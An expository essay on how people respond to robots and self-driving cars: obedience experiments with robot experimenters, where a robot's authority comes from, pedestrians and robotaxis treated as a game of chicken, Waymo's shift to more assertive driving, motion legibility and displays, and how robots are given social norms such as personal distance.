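Building designers have good reasons to want a robot that people will follow. Georgia Tech notes that people often stay put when a fire alarm sounds, or pass a nearby exit to reach the entrance they know. Wagner cites the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, many of them at choke points. A robot that nearly everyone follows can relieve a crowded exit, but if it malfunctions, it can lead people into the fire. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) concludes that robots should mainly keep out of people's way during an evacuation, because of the risk of overtrust and worries about legal liability.

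### Obeying a robot experimenter

The evacuation robot offered people a way out, which they wanted. In obedience experiments, a robot presses people to do something they would rather not do, so if they comply, it is less likely to be because they think the robot knows best.

Cormier, Newman and colleagues, in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, had volunteers rename computer files by hand. According to Discover's *Apparently we all welcome our new robot overlords* (2014), the experimenter was either a 27-year-old man or a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, both called Jim. Volunteers were told that the robot had advanced artificial intelligence, but a researcher in the next room was controlling it. They were also told twice that they could quit at any time. If they tried to, Jim urged them to continue, and the session ended after 80 minutes or a fifth objection.

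IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% of volunteers kept renaming files to the end when a man gave the orders, compared with 46% when a small desktop robot did. The robot was clearly the weaker authority, but nearly half of its volunteers still worked for 80 minutes despite saying that they wanted to stop. Some argued with the robot first. Others assumed that it was malfunctioning when it asked for something odd, or thought that a person was really in charge.

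Members of the same group then varied the robot in experiments reported in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016). About half of the participants again kept at a tedious task after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether people thought it was acting by itself or under remote control. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has.

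*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) also reports only weak effects of the robot's body. Participants searched blurry radar images for military vehicles, and when they asked to stop, a coach urged them to keep practising. The coach was a person, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner). On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, the Nao scores about 46 and the Roomba less than 1. People kept practising for the robots for up to 11 minutes, though they complied more with the human coach. Whether the coach was in the room or on a video screen also made little difference. The first of the paper's two studies had only ten people in each group, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

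A Polish team adapted Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give what they believed were painful electric shocks to a person in the next room. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used a milder version of the procedure, with 20 people taking orders from a professor and 20 from a humanoid robot. Obedience was very high in both groups, and the study found no effect of who gave the orders. But nearly everyone obeyed the professor, so the robot could not have produced much more obedience, and groups of 20 are too small to reliably show whether it produced somewhat less.

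Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) returned to dull work in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*. They found that 63% of people obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a human supervisor, a much smaller gap than in the file-renaming experiment. People also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot. Some who obeyed it may have done so half-heartedly, so counting only who stays to the end overstates the robot's success as a supervisor. Young and Cormier (2014), in *Can robots be managers, too?*, had suggested that robots might one day take over at least some of a manager's simpler tasks, but an employer considering this would need to know how well people work for a robot as well as whether they obey it.

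People seem especially reluctant to let robots punish them. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites work by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered. If people refuse a robot supervisor's punishments, it has to rely on persuasion or call someone who can enforce them.

### Where a robot's authority comes from

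A robot's authority could come from its looks, the job it appears to be doing, or the institution behind it. Looks seem to matter least, since people obeyed a covered vacuum cleaner about as much as a humanoid.

A robot's looks may matter more when it asks for a favour, though not always as one would expect. Tall people tend to get more compliance than short people. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested whether tall robots do too. Forty-four students thought they had finished an experiment and were waiting for their course credit when a robotic service table rolled in, carrying a tablet that invited them to answer 300 questions voluntarily. The table was 95 cm tall for half the students and 132 cm for the rest.

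About the same number of students picked up the tablet in each group, 17 of 22 with the short table and 15 of 22 with the tall one. But they agreed to answer an average of 133 questions for the short table and 81 for the tall one, and reported less discomfort with the short one. The difference in questions answered was only just significant (p = 0.05), and a repeat could easily fail to find it. Height may have a different effect when a person speaks through the robot. Faber and colleagues cite an experiment with telepresence robots, which let someone attend a meeting by video. Operators had less authority if the robot was shorter than the person they were talking to.

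People were much more likely to let a robot into the dormitory when it appeared to have a job. Only 3 of the 16 people who met the plain robot alone let it in, but 16 of 21 did when the same robot appeared to be delivering food. The words "Emergency Guide Robot" may have had a similar effect at Georgia Tech, where the researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" during the alarm.

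The institution behind a robot probably matters too, but the obedience experiments can't show how much, because in all of them a research team had recruited the volunteers and put the robot in charge. People who saw a human experimenter as the real authority were right. Yet the institution can't be the whole explanation, because people obeyed the man far more than the Nao called Jim, even though both had the same job and the same university behind them. Perhaps they doubted that the robot understood their objections, or felt less embarrassed about refusing it. A better test of the institution's effect would have identical robots give the same order, some with a police badge and some with a delivery firm's logo.

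Giving a robot a more senior role made it less persuasive in Saunderson and Nejat's University of Toronto study, which involved 32 people and Pepper, a humanoid robot. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that for half of them Pepper was the experimenter, with no human in the room. For the others, Saunderson ran the experiment and introduced Pepper as a helper. Pepper made suggestions during memory tasks, and also offered money for right answers or took it away for wrong ones. University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* reports that people were generally more willing to take advice from the helper, and that men seemed particularly averse to the robot in charge. Saunderson suggests that people may not see a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by it.

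This conflicts less with the obedience experiments than it may seem to, because Pepper offered advice that people could weigh against their own memory, while the Nao pressed them to carry on with a chore. A robot may get people to keep working without convincing them of anything. A human experimenter also vouched for the helper, whereas the robot in charge had to establish its position alone. People may therefore listen to a robot more when a person they accept has introduced it, which would fit the importance of the institution.

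Other experiments have given mixed results. The review of compliance in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention* cites one study in which people complied more with a robot they thought had more authority than the experimenter. In another, people working with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority.

Robots can also sway people without any authority. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people chose which of two words better described a set of pictures, then heard two robots' choices. When both robots disagreed with them, people changed their answer in about one trial in four. The researchers had picked pictures that fitted both words about equally well, so people had little to lose by changing their answer.

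### Guards, patrols and traffic robots

Most people in one field experiment obeyed a robot guarding a door, a role closer to a real job than running an experiment. On two Sunday afternoons, a large two-armed robot stood in front of an exit from a public building and told people to use another exit 30 metres away. Nobody had recruited these people, and they had room to walk round the robot. At first it spoke and held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. Later it had no sign, but it spread its arms and raised its body when people kept coming, and 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed.

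People rated the robot with the moving arms as more aggressive, so the researchers' attempt to make it more commanding may have backfired. The missing sign may also explain the drop in compliance, since people associate signs with official permission to close a door. The drop is also small enough to be due to chance. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention* cites research by Agrawal and Williams as showing that people comply more with a guard robot they see as human-like. In the field experiment, those who obeyed rated the robot slightly higher for human likeness than those who did not (2.74 against 2.55 out of 5), but a difference this small is very weak evidence.

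The experiment shows that many people will accept a short detour on the word of an unfamiliar robot, without a researcher asking them to. It does not show whether they would walk 300 metres or hand over a bag for searching.

Cities have used robots in similar roles. In May 2020 Singapore's parks agency sent Spot, a four-legged robot, through a park to play a recorded message asking visitors to keep their distance during the pandemic. In 2021 a government agency there tested wheeled robots called Xavier, which looked for people smoking in prohibited places and for gatherings that broke pandemic rules. The robots displayed messages to these people and alerted officers in a control room. New York's police put a Knightscope K5 patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it within months. It mainly recorded video, and officers accompanied it.

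Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo, has had large humanoid traffic robots since 2013. They raise their arms and show red and green lights to drivers and pedestrians. Drivers already know what a red light means, so the fact that they stop for these robots is not good evidence that they accept orders from robots.

Little public data exists on how many people obeyed any of these machines. A useful study would compare a robot with a sign, an ordinary traffic light and a human officer at the same place, and count people who didn't know they were being studied. Even then, it would be hard to separate the robot's authority from that of the police. A smoker who puts out a cigarette in front of a Xavier robot may be thinking of the officer in the control room, who can send someone to fine him.

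## How people and self-driving machines settle who goes first

A robotaxi and a pedestrian at a crossing need the same few metres of road, and one has to let the other go first. Whoever waits loses time, so their interests conflict, unlike those of oncoming drivers, who don't mind which side of the road they keep to as long as they match. A collision is still worse for both than waiting. Game theorists call this kind of situation chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

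### Crossing the road as a game of chicken

| | The car gives way | The car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian crosses | The pedestrian saves time, the car loses some | The car hits the pedestrian |
| The pedestrian waits | Both lose time | The car saves time, the pedestrian loses some |

When a pedestrian and a self-driving car both want to go first, there are two stable outcomes: the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Each is stable because neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other, so a pedestrian or car known for always giving way will usually end up waiting.

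Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that self-driving cars will have a reputation for yielding. On most streets today, he writes, pedestrians let cars go first even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is never drunk, and its makers program it to obey the law and brake for people. If pedestrians know this and the car has room to stop, they can step out when they like. Cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason.

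Some invented numbers show how much depends on recognising the machine. Suppose that crossing now is worth 1 unit to a pedestrian, and that a collision would cost her 10,000. If p is the chance that a car fails to yield and hits her, she gains by crossing when

1 > 10,000 × p, or p < 1/10,000

If human drivers fail 1 time in 1,000, a pedestrian's expected loss from crossing is 10 units, ten times what she would gain, so she waits. If self-driving cars fail only 1 time in 1,000,000, her expected loss is 0.01 units, so she will cross in front of any car she recognises as self-driving, even if it is the only one in the city.

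If she can't tell the cars apart, she has to go by the average. When a share m of the traffic drives itself,

p = (1 − m)/1,000 + m/1,000,000

This falls below 1/10,000 only when m exceeds 900/999, or about 90%. If half the traffic were self-driving, she would still expect to lose about 5 units by stepping out.

A firm that expects people to take advantage of its self-driving cars has a reason to disguise them. The Drive reports Millard-Ball's caveat that people may wait if they cannot tell which cars are self-driving, and mentions Volvo's strategy of leaving its cars unmarked. Waymo's robotaxis have conspicuous sensors on their roofs, so if the invented numbers were roughly right, people in San Francisco should already be walking out in front of them.

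The example leaves out at least two things that would hold pedestrians back. First, a robotaxi is rarely the only car on the road. A pedestrian crossing two lanes may have a robotaxi in one and a human driver in the other, and the human driver alone is enough to make her wait. Second, the example assumes that she makes a single, final choice, whereas real pedestrians can put a foot in the road, see whether the car slows, and step back if it doesn't. This makes it safer to test any car, including one with a human driver.

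Millard-Ball expects the cars' caution to slow them down most in dense city centres. Planners could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing people who cross in the wrong place, or by giving more streets to pedestrians. According to UC Santa Cruz, he thinks being slowed down may hamper the cars' adoption, presumably because passengers in a hurry would prefer a human driver, whom pedestrians are more afraid to step in front of. He also warns that self-driving cars could cut in front of one another, because the car behind can be relied on to brake.

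### Exploitation and reciprocity in experiments

People might hold back from exploiting a cautious machine out of habit or a sense of fairness. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Algorithm exploitation*, a set of nine experiments in which participants played economic games with a partner described as either a person or an AI. The experiments used four classic games and a new one about returning favours. The classic games included chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

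Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, but they cooperated less with it than with a person and exploited its cooperation more. Distrust therefore cannot explain the difference. In a later study, Karpus and colleagues found this difference among Americans but not among Japanese participants, who treated human and AI partners much the same. It is therefore not a fixed feature of how people deal with machines.

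The games probably overstate how willing people would be to make a robotaxi wait when it has a passenger, since the passenger would be delayed too. An empty robotaxi or a delivery robot is closer to the AI partner in the games.

Machines that avoid collisions can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people drive small robotic cars over the internet. Each pair's cars had to get past each other, and a driver who gave way lost time. Because each pair met repeatedly, the drivers could take turns giving way, a simple form of reciprocity. Some drivers had automatic braking, some had automatic steering that swerved to avoid a crash, and others had no help.

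Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. Drivers with automatic steering never came to reciprocate, and they kept pursuing their own interests after the researchers switched it off. Letting drivers message each other generally helped them make mutual concessions, but those with automatic steering rarely sent messages.

Shirado and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because two drivers facing each other still have to work out who goes first after an automatic stop, whereas an automatic swerve settles this for them, so neither has a favour to return. The experiment used toy-sized cars that could hurt nobody, all driven by people, so it does not show how people will behave towards robotaxis. It does suggest that a technology can prevent crashes and still weaken the habit of taking turns.

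A driver who lets a robotaxi in will probably never meet that car again, which makes it harder to take turns. Drivers have the same problem with most human strangers, but they still let each other in, expecting that somebody else will do the same for them. A fleet could support this norm if its cars let people in about as often as people let them in.

### Pedestrians and cars with no visible driver

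Researchers first studied this on real streets with cars that only looked driverless. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat, fitted the car with fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", and had it driven round the Stanford campus. A colleague with a radio told the driver when someone was coming, so that the car and the person reached the crossing together. The team filmed 67 people, 49 at the exit of a car park and 18 at a roundabout popular with cyclists, and interviewed 30, of whom 26 thought the car was driving itself.

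Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of the car. Both met it on the second day, when the hidden driver approached faster, braked later and, after stopping, briefly moved off again as people were about to cross. Others that day slowed down, stopped or looked around for a driver. Only one person seemed upset, and even that person was lenient, saying that "if it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction".

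The experiment shows that most people can cross in front of a car without seeing a driver, which many designers had doubted. It is weak evidence about whether people exploit driverless cars. Pedestrians at the car park had the right of way, and the team did not film people meeting an ordinary car at the same spot, so it is unclear whether the driverless car made them bolder. People on a Silicon Valley campus may also have been unusually curious about the technology, and the team interviewed only those willing to stop.

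In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) also hid a driver to make a car look driverless, and recorded 520 pedestrians at the University of Nottingham. The driver kept to the campus limit of 20 miles per hour and gave way to everyone. Only four people crossed behind the car instead of in front of it, and more than 80% kept up their pace. Forty-seven people gestured to thank the car or its seemingly absent driver. Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 37 said they trusted the car to stop.

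Other hidden-driver studies have found more of an effect. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), with 130 people in the Netherlands, confirmed that pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met a car with a hidden driver. Large and colleagues cite a study in which some people played with the car to test its sensors, and another in which pedestrians felt less safe and some crossed behind the car. The playing may come from curiosity, in which case it should become rarer as people get used to the cars.

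Tech Brew's *In San Francisco, robotaxis navigate more than just steep streets* (2023) describes pedestrians and drivers giving Waymo's robotaxis a wide berth, which is closer to the opposite of what Millard-Ball predicted. But when the reporter's robotaxi turned left across a lane of traffic that had slowed for a pedestrian, and the car was still turning when the traffic started moving again, other drivers honked and one raised a middle finger.

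Robotaxis don't always yield to pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, recorded more than a dozen driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing near his home. Fowler would take one step off the kerb and wait to see whether the car stopped (Slashdot, *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*). He argues that Californian law requires the cars to stop. Waymo replied that its software looks for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and that a robotaxi might not stop if the cars beside it don't.

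Fowler's method is a careful person's way of playing chicken, and it seems to lose against software that treats a person standing still as a person waiting. Someone who kept walking might have got a different result. This would reward boldness, much as Millard-Ball feared, while leaving hesitant pedestrians, such as people who are slow or unsteady on their feet, no better off than they are with human drivers. (A dozen recordings at one crossing say little about how often robotaxis fail to yield in general, and Fowler was testing them on purpose.)

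Robotaxis are common enough in San Francisco that someone could settle whether pedestrians take advantage of their caution by counting how often people step out in front of them and in front of human-driven cars at the same crossings. Without such counts, we can say only that people readily exploit cautious machines in games, and that the gridlock Millard-Ball imagined has not stopped Waymo from running several hundred thousand trips a week.

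### When stopping makes things worse

Much of the trouble that researchers have documented comes from misunderstanding rather than from people trying to take advantage of the car. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, shot mostly by enthusiasts riding in self-driving cars. University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) recounts one of their examples. A family of four was standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there was no marked crossing. As the car slowed, the parents waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. The family took this as an offer and began to cross, then jumped back when the car moved off. The person in the back seat wound down the window and shouted an apology for the car.

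According to the chicken game, the family should have crossed once the car gave way. But the game as drawn above leaves out how each player learns what the other has chosen. People signal their choices partly through movement. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how road users combine small movements to make offers, accept them and show urgency. The parents waved to decline the car's offer, but the car had no way to interpret the wave.

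Four-way stops, where whoever arrives first should go first, cause similar trouble. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes self-driving cars that pull up, stop and take a long time to start again. Sometimes another driver gives up waiting and sets off just as the self-driving car starts to move, so the self-driving car stops again. Human drivers avoid most of these standoffs by watching for another car to creep forward or slow slightly, and responding within a fraction of a second.

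Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding on them for long periods, argues that a machine is still interacting with the people around it when it stops, because they will read meaning into the stop. If someone makes room for a bus, she argues, it should speed up and take the gap. Firms have tended to design stopping as the safe fallback, as Serve did with the delivery robot that Chaney hit while riding his scooter.

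Close analysis of video works well for showing, second by second, how an encounter goes wrong, but it can't establish how often this happens, especially when the clips come from people who chose what to upload. Most of the footage from 2023 and earlier also predates large changes in how Waymo's cars drive.

### More assertive robotaxis

By June 2025, passengers and researchers in San Francisco had noticed that Waymo's cars were driving less timidly. William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been tracking the changes, gave the *San Francisco Chronicle* a ride-along, which SFist (2025) summarised. One change was that the cars started rolling at a crossing when a pedestrian had almost reached the other side. Human drivers do this constantly, although it is technically against the rules.

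Waymo confirmed that it had deliberately made its cars drive more assertively. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior product director, as saying that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that overly passive cars become disruptive. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, had avoided taking Waymos downtown after one sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but she now found them at least as agile as an Uber driver.

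Ludwick gave the example of a delivery van blocking a street with a double yellow line. The law forbids drivers from crossing the line, but also from obstructing traffic. Most people would drive round the van, and Waymo's cars now do too. Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Embodied AI in Action*, a summary of a panel of engineers and other specialists. They argue that regulators should stop expecting perfect obedience and ask firms for a clear ranking of which rules take priority.

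Other manoeuvres are harder to defend on those grounds. Bindley saw a Waymo set off out of turn at a four-way stop, alongside the car next to it, and then change lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno, south of the city, pulled one over in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn. One resident said a friend had described a robotaxi rolling through a stop sign, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Marc Schreiber, who was on foot, was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front bumper. He guessed correctly that someone had changed the programming.

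Millard-Ball assumed that a self-driving car loses a game of chicken with pedestrians because it can't credibly threaten to run anyone over. Waymo's changes suggest a way round this. A car can leave less of a gap, start moving sooner and keep its speed when someone is merely standing at the kerb, while remaining ready to brake for anyone who steps out. Pedestrians who can't be sure it will stop then have some reason to wait. They also have less reason to relax around it, even if they have no intention of exploiting it.

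#### What followed

Waymo's crash figures show no sign that assertive driving has made its cars more dangerous. In December 2025, Bindley cited the company's figures of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and a total of 100 million driverless miles. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer over more than 220 million miles through March 2026, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 84% fewer involving cyclists. By September, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

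These are running totals, so years of cautious driving could mask a recent bad spell. But the average rose while the mileage more than doubled between the first figure and the second, so the later miles can't have been much worse than the earlier ones. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

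Crash figures leave out encounters in which a pedestrian jumps out of the way in time. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruption to emergency services. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child near a school. IIHS, an American road safety institute, notes that the injuries were minor and that federal investigators opened an inquiry. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* lists an earlier recall over illegal behaviour around school buses. Nobody has shown that the assertive driving style caused any of this, and cautious cars had close calls too.

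The change did not end the freezing either. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), readers still described cars that stopped or overreacted at minor obstacles and held up traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports a November 2026 recall, partly over problems at junctions where a person was directing traffic by hand. Assertiveness helps only when a car can interpret what the people around it are doing, including a police officer's hand signals.

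Passengers disagree about how cautious robotaxis should be. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 robotaxi users in Chinese cities and took 22 rides themselves. Over-cautious driving was among the users' most prominent complaints, yet some felt safer than with a human driver because the car was careful and obeyed the law. All 18 were under 30, and none was speaking as a pedestrian. A firm that tunes its cars to satisfy passengers will hear much less from other road users whom the cars delay.

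### How machines show what they are about to do

A machine can signal its intentions through its movement, its position, or lights, displays and sounds. Roboticists often want its motion to be predictable or legible, two goals that can conflict. *Legibility and predictability of robot motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines motion as predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and as legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

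Imagine a robot arm reaching for one of two cups that stand side by side. If you know which cup it is reaching for, you expect it to go straight there. But for most of the way, a straight path to the left cup looks much like one to the right. If the arm swings out to the left, you can tell its goal earlier, though the route is odd. Dragan and colleagues therefore score legibility by the probability an observer would assign to the true goal as the motion unfolds, with more weight on the early part. They score predictability by the efficiency of the whole path, assuming that people expect robots to move efficiently.

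Pedestrians can use a car's braking to judge whether it will stop. Suppose a pedestrian thinks an approaching car is as likely to stop as not, and that nine in ten cars that are going to stop have begun braking by 40 metres away, compared with one in ten of those that aren't. If she sees the car braking at that distance, the chance that it will stop rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If she doesn't, it falls to 10%. A self-driving car that brakes hard and late might stop safely, but she will have spent several seconds thinking it probably wouldn't.

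The brief restart in the *Ghost Driver* study had the opposite effect to legible braking because it wrongly signaled that the car was about to go. It caused almost all the hesitation that Rothenbücher and colleagues saw. A robotaxi that rolls forward before a pedestrian has finished crossing may have a similar effect, even if its software would always prevent a collision.

People who encounter a real car seem to rely mainly on its motion. When Large and colleagues asked people what had mattered most in deciding whether to cross, 40% of the answers were the car's speed, 29% its distance, 16% its display and 11% its position in the road. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) likewise uses a hidden-driver study to question whether cars need special lights or screens to replace a driver's gestures.

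Designers have put much of their effort into replacing eye contact, but it is unclear how much pedestrians depend on it. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. Large and colleagues report that observers disagree, with some finding little eye contact at ordinary crossings. Pedestrians also manage to cross when darkness or a reflective windscreen keeps them from seeing the driver. Staring may work partly by embarrassing the driver into stopping, and no display on a robotaxi could reproduce this effect.

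#### Displays and lights

The Nottingham study compared three displays with no display. One showed a smiling face whose eyes looked towards the pedestrians, with the words "I'm giving way". Another showed a car symbol with the words "Giving way". The third was an abstract design that only hinted at human features. Fifteen of 23 people found the face clear and 14 of 23 found the car symbol clear, but 15 of 18 found the abstract design unclear. Both clearer displays used words, so the wording may have mattered more than the face.

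Few people needed a display to decide to cross. Of the 43 who had been waiting at the kerb, 17 had noticed a display before they decided, and 10 said that it had influenced them. People looked longer when the car showed the face (2.9 seconds on average, against 1.9 with no display) and took longer to cross (8.5 seconds, against 7.6). Large and colleagues consider the extra attention an advantage. On a busier road it could be a drawback, because a pedestrian looking at the face is not watching for other cars.

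The same respondents mostly said they would expect future self-driving cars to use explicit signals such as gestures, lights and sounds. People apparently want displays more than they use them. A display might still reassure someone who is nervous about the cars, or help when a car has stopped and its motion no longer shows what it will do. Neither the Stanford nor the Nottingham study tested whether displays prevent collisions, and much of the other research took place in virtual reality, where participants face no real time pressure or physical danger from the cars.

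A light that only shows that a car is driving itself might help people interpret a slow start or an unexpected stop. But it has a different drawback. In the example at the start, the unmarked car is protected because it looks like all the others, and a light on its roof would remove that protection.

There is much less evidence about position. The panel that Li and colleagues summarise preferred lane position and style of movement to external lights and buzzers, but this was professional opinion, not an experimental result. For humanoids, Nguyen and colleagues note that people also read intent from gaze and posture. A humanoid that turns its head before turning a corner could use a signal people already understand, provided its head turns the way its body will go.

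A display can also go too far by instructing pedestrians, as "You may cross now" does. A message such as "giving way" describes what the car is doing and leaves the decision to the pedestrian. Large and colleagues report that most researchers favour this kind of message, and that the Highway Code similarly tells British drivers not to wave or flash their lights to invite people across. A driver can answer only for their own car, and a pedestrian who is waved across may step past it into the path of another.

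## How robots are given social norms, and whose norms they follow

A British driver who reads the Highway Code's advice not to wave people across the road already knows what waving is and can guess why it is risky, but a robot's makers have to turn a norm like this into something software can compute. They can write a rule by hand, have the robot's route planner penalize routes that break the norm, or have the robot learn from what people do and say.

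### Personal distance as a rule and as a cost

Much of this work concerns how close a robot may come to people. Engineers usually start from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into zones. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) gives his boundaries as 0.45 m for intimate space, 1.2 m for personal space and 3.6 m for social space. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) describes planners that keep the robot outside a circle around each person.

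A strict boundary is easy to check but can leave the robot with nowhere to go. If two people stand 2 m apart on either side of a path, no robot can pass between them and stay 1.2 m from both. The robot has to stop, and may then block the path.

Planners can avoid this by treating closeness as a cost. Suppose a robot can take a 10 m route that passes 0.5 m from a person, or a 10.8 m route that passes 1.2 m away. Its planner adds up the length of the route and a penalty that falls linearly to zero at 1.2 m:

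cost = length of route + w × (1.2 − closest distance to the person)

The part in brackets is the intrusion, and w is the weight the planner gives to each metre of it. The short route intrudes by 0.7 m and costs 10 + 0.7w. The long one does not intrude at all and costs 10.8. The robot therefore goes round when

0.7w > 0.8, or w > 1.14 (approximately)

Raising w from 1 to 2 increases the short route's penalty from 10.7 to 11.4, so the robot takes the longer route instead of brushing past.

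Someone at the firm has to choose w, which means judging how much a stranger's comfort is worth. A firm that loses money on slow deliveries has a reason to set w low. The 1.2 m threshold is also a choice. Earlier research cited by Wojcikiewicz and colleagues found that pedestrians typically keep only about 0.75 m apart when passing one another. If the penalty began at 0.75 m, the short route would intrude by only 0.25 m, and the robot would go around only if w exceeded 3.2.

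Experiments give some guidance on how far robots should stay from people. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 people each walk towards a robot in a hallway five times. Comfort rose sharply at around 0.5 m and levelled off at greater distances. It averaged 4.04 out of 5 when the robot moved at 1.4 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and 3.56 when it moved twice as fast. But the volunteers' average age was under 26 and most were already familiar with mobile robots, so 0.5 m may be too close for many other people.

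People in real public places leave robots more room than they leave each other, at least when they can. Comparing recordings from Europe, North America and Asia, Wojcikiewicz and colleagues found that pedestrians kept about 0.23 m further from a moving robot than from other pedestrians in less crowded conditions, but only about 0.05 m further in denser crowds. The gap grew with the robot's speed. (Much of the evidence comes from Lausanne, where the robot was a mobility vehicle with a person on board, so some pedestrians may have been making room for the rider.)

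No single distance between a robot and a person suits all conditions. Personal space may not be circular either, and some researchers prefer an egg shape, with more space in front of the person than behind. Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2026), in *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation*, reviewed 39 studies and concluded that personal space changes with culture, task and setting. Thirty of the studies took place in laboratories and only two outdoors in real surroundings, so designers of street robots have little evidence to guide them.

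### Learning from how people walk

Instead of choosing w, engineers can try to infer it from people's behaviour. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) describes a popular method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which software observes the routes people take and infers the penalties that would make those routes the best ones. A person who takes the 10.8 m route in the example must have a w above 1.14. If she declines to walk 2 m further to avoid the same intrusion, her w must be below about 2.86. Many such choices narrow the range, and the same method can learn habits such as passing on the right.

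A robot also has to predict how people will respond to it. If its planner assumes that nobody will make room, every route through a crowd can look blocked, and the robot freezes. People do make room, but calculating everyone's responses to everyone else quickly becomes impossible. If seven walkers can each choose among eight directions at each of 20 moments, there are 8¹⁴⁰ possible combinations of paths.

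Another weakness of copying behaviour is that people don't always follow their own norms. A commuter who squeezes past others because he is late may agree that he shouldn't. Prohibitions are especially hard to learn by watching, since a robot in a well-behaved community will rarely see anyone break one.

### Teaching norms that depend on the place

In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) propose asking people directly about norms. Their definition of a norm is close to Bicchieri's, but it ties each norm to a context and adds a number for the strength of the demand, from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strongest requirement.

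To collect norms, researchers showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. For each scene, one group had a minute to type what one is supposed to do there, and the other group what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then took each group's ten most common answers for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 requirements, 70 appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A robot that learned the requirements for a library would apparently still have to learn most of those for a beach.

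The lists probably exaggerate how much norms differ between scenes. Nobody can type every norm that applies to a scene in a minute, so a norm missing from a list may still apply. In a second study, 100 people saw a scene with possible norms and said whether each applied. They recognised nearly all the requirements from that scene's list, but also accepted about half of those from other scenes' lists.

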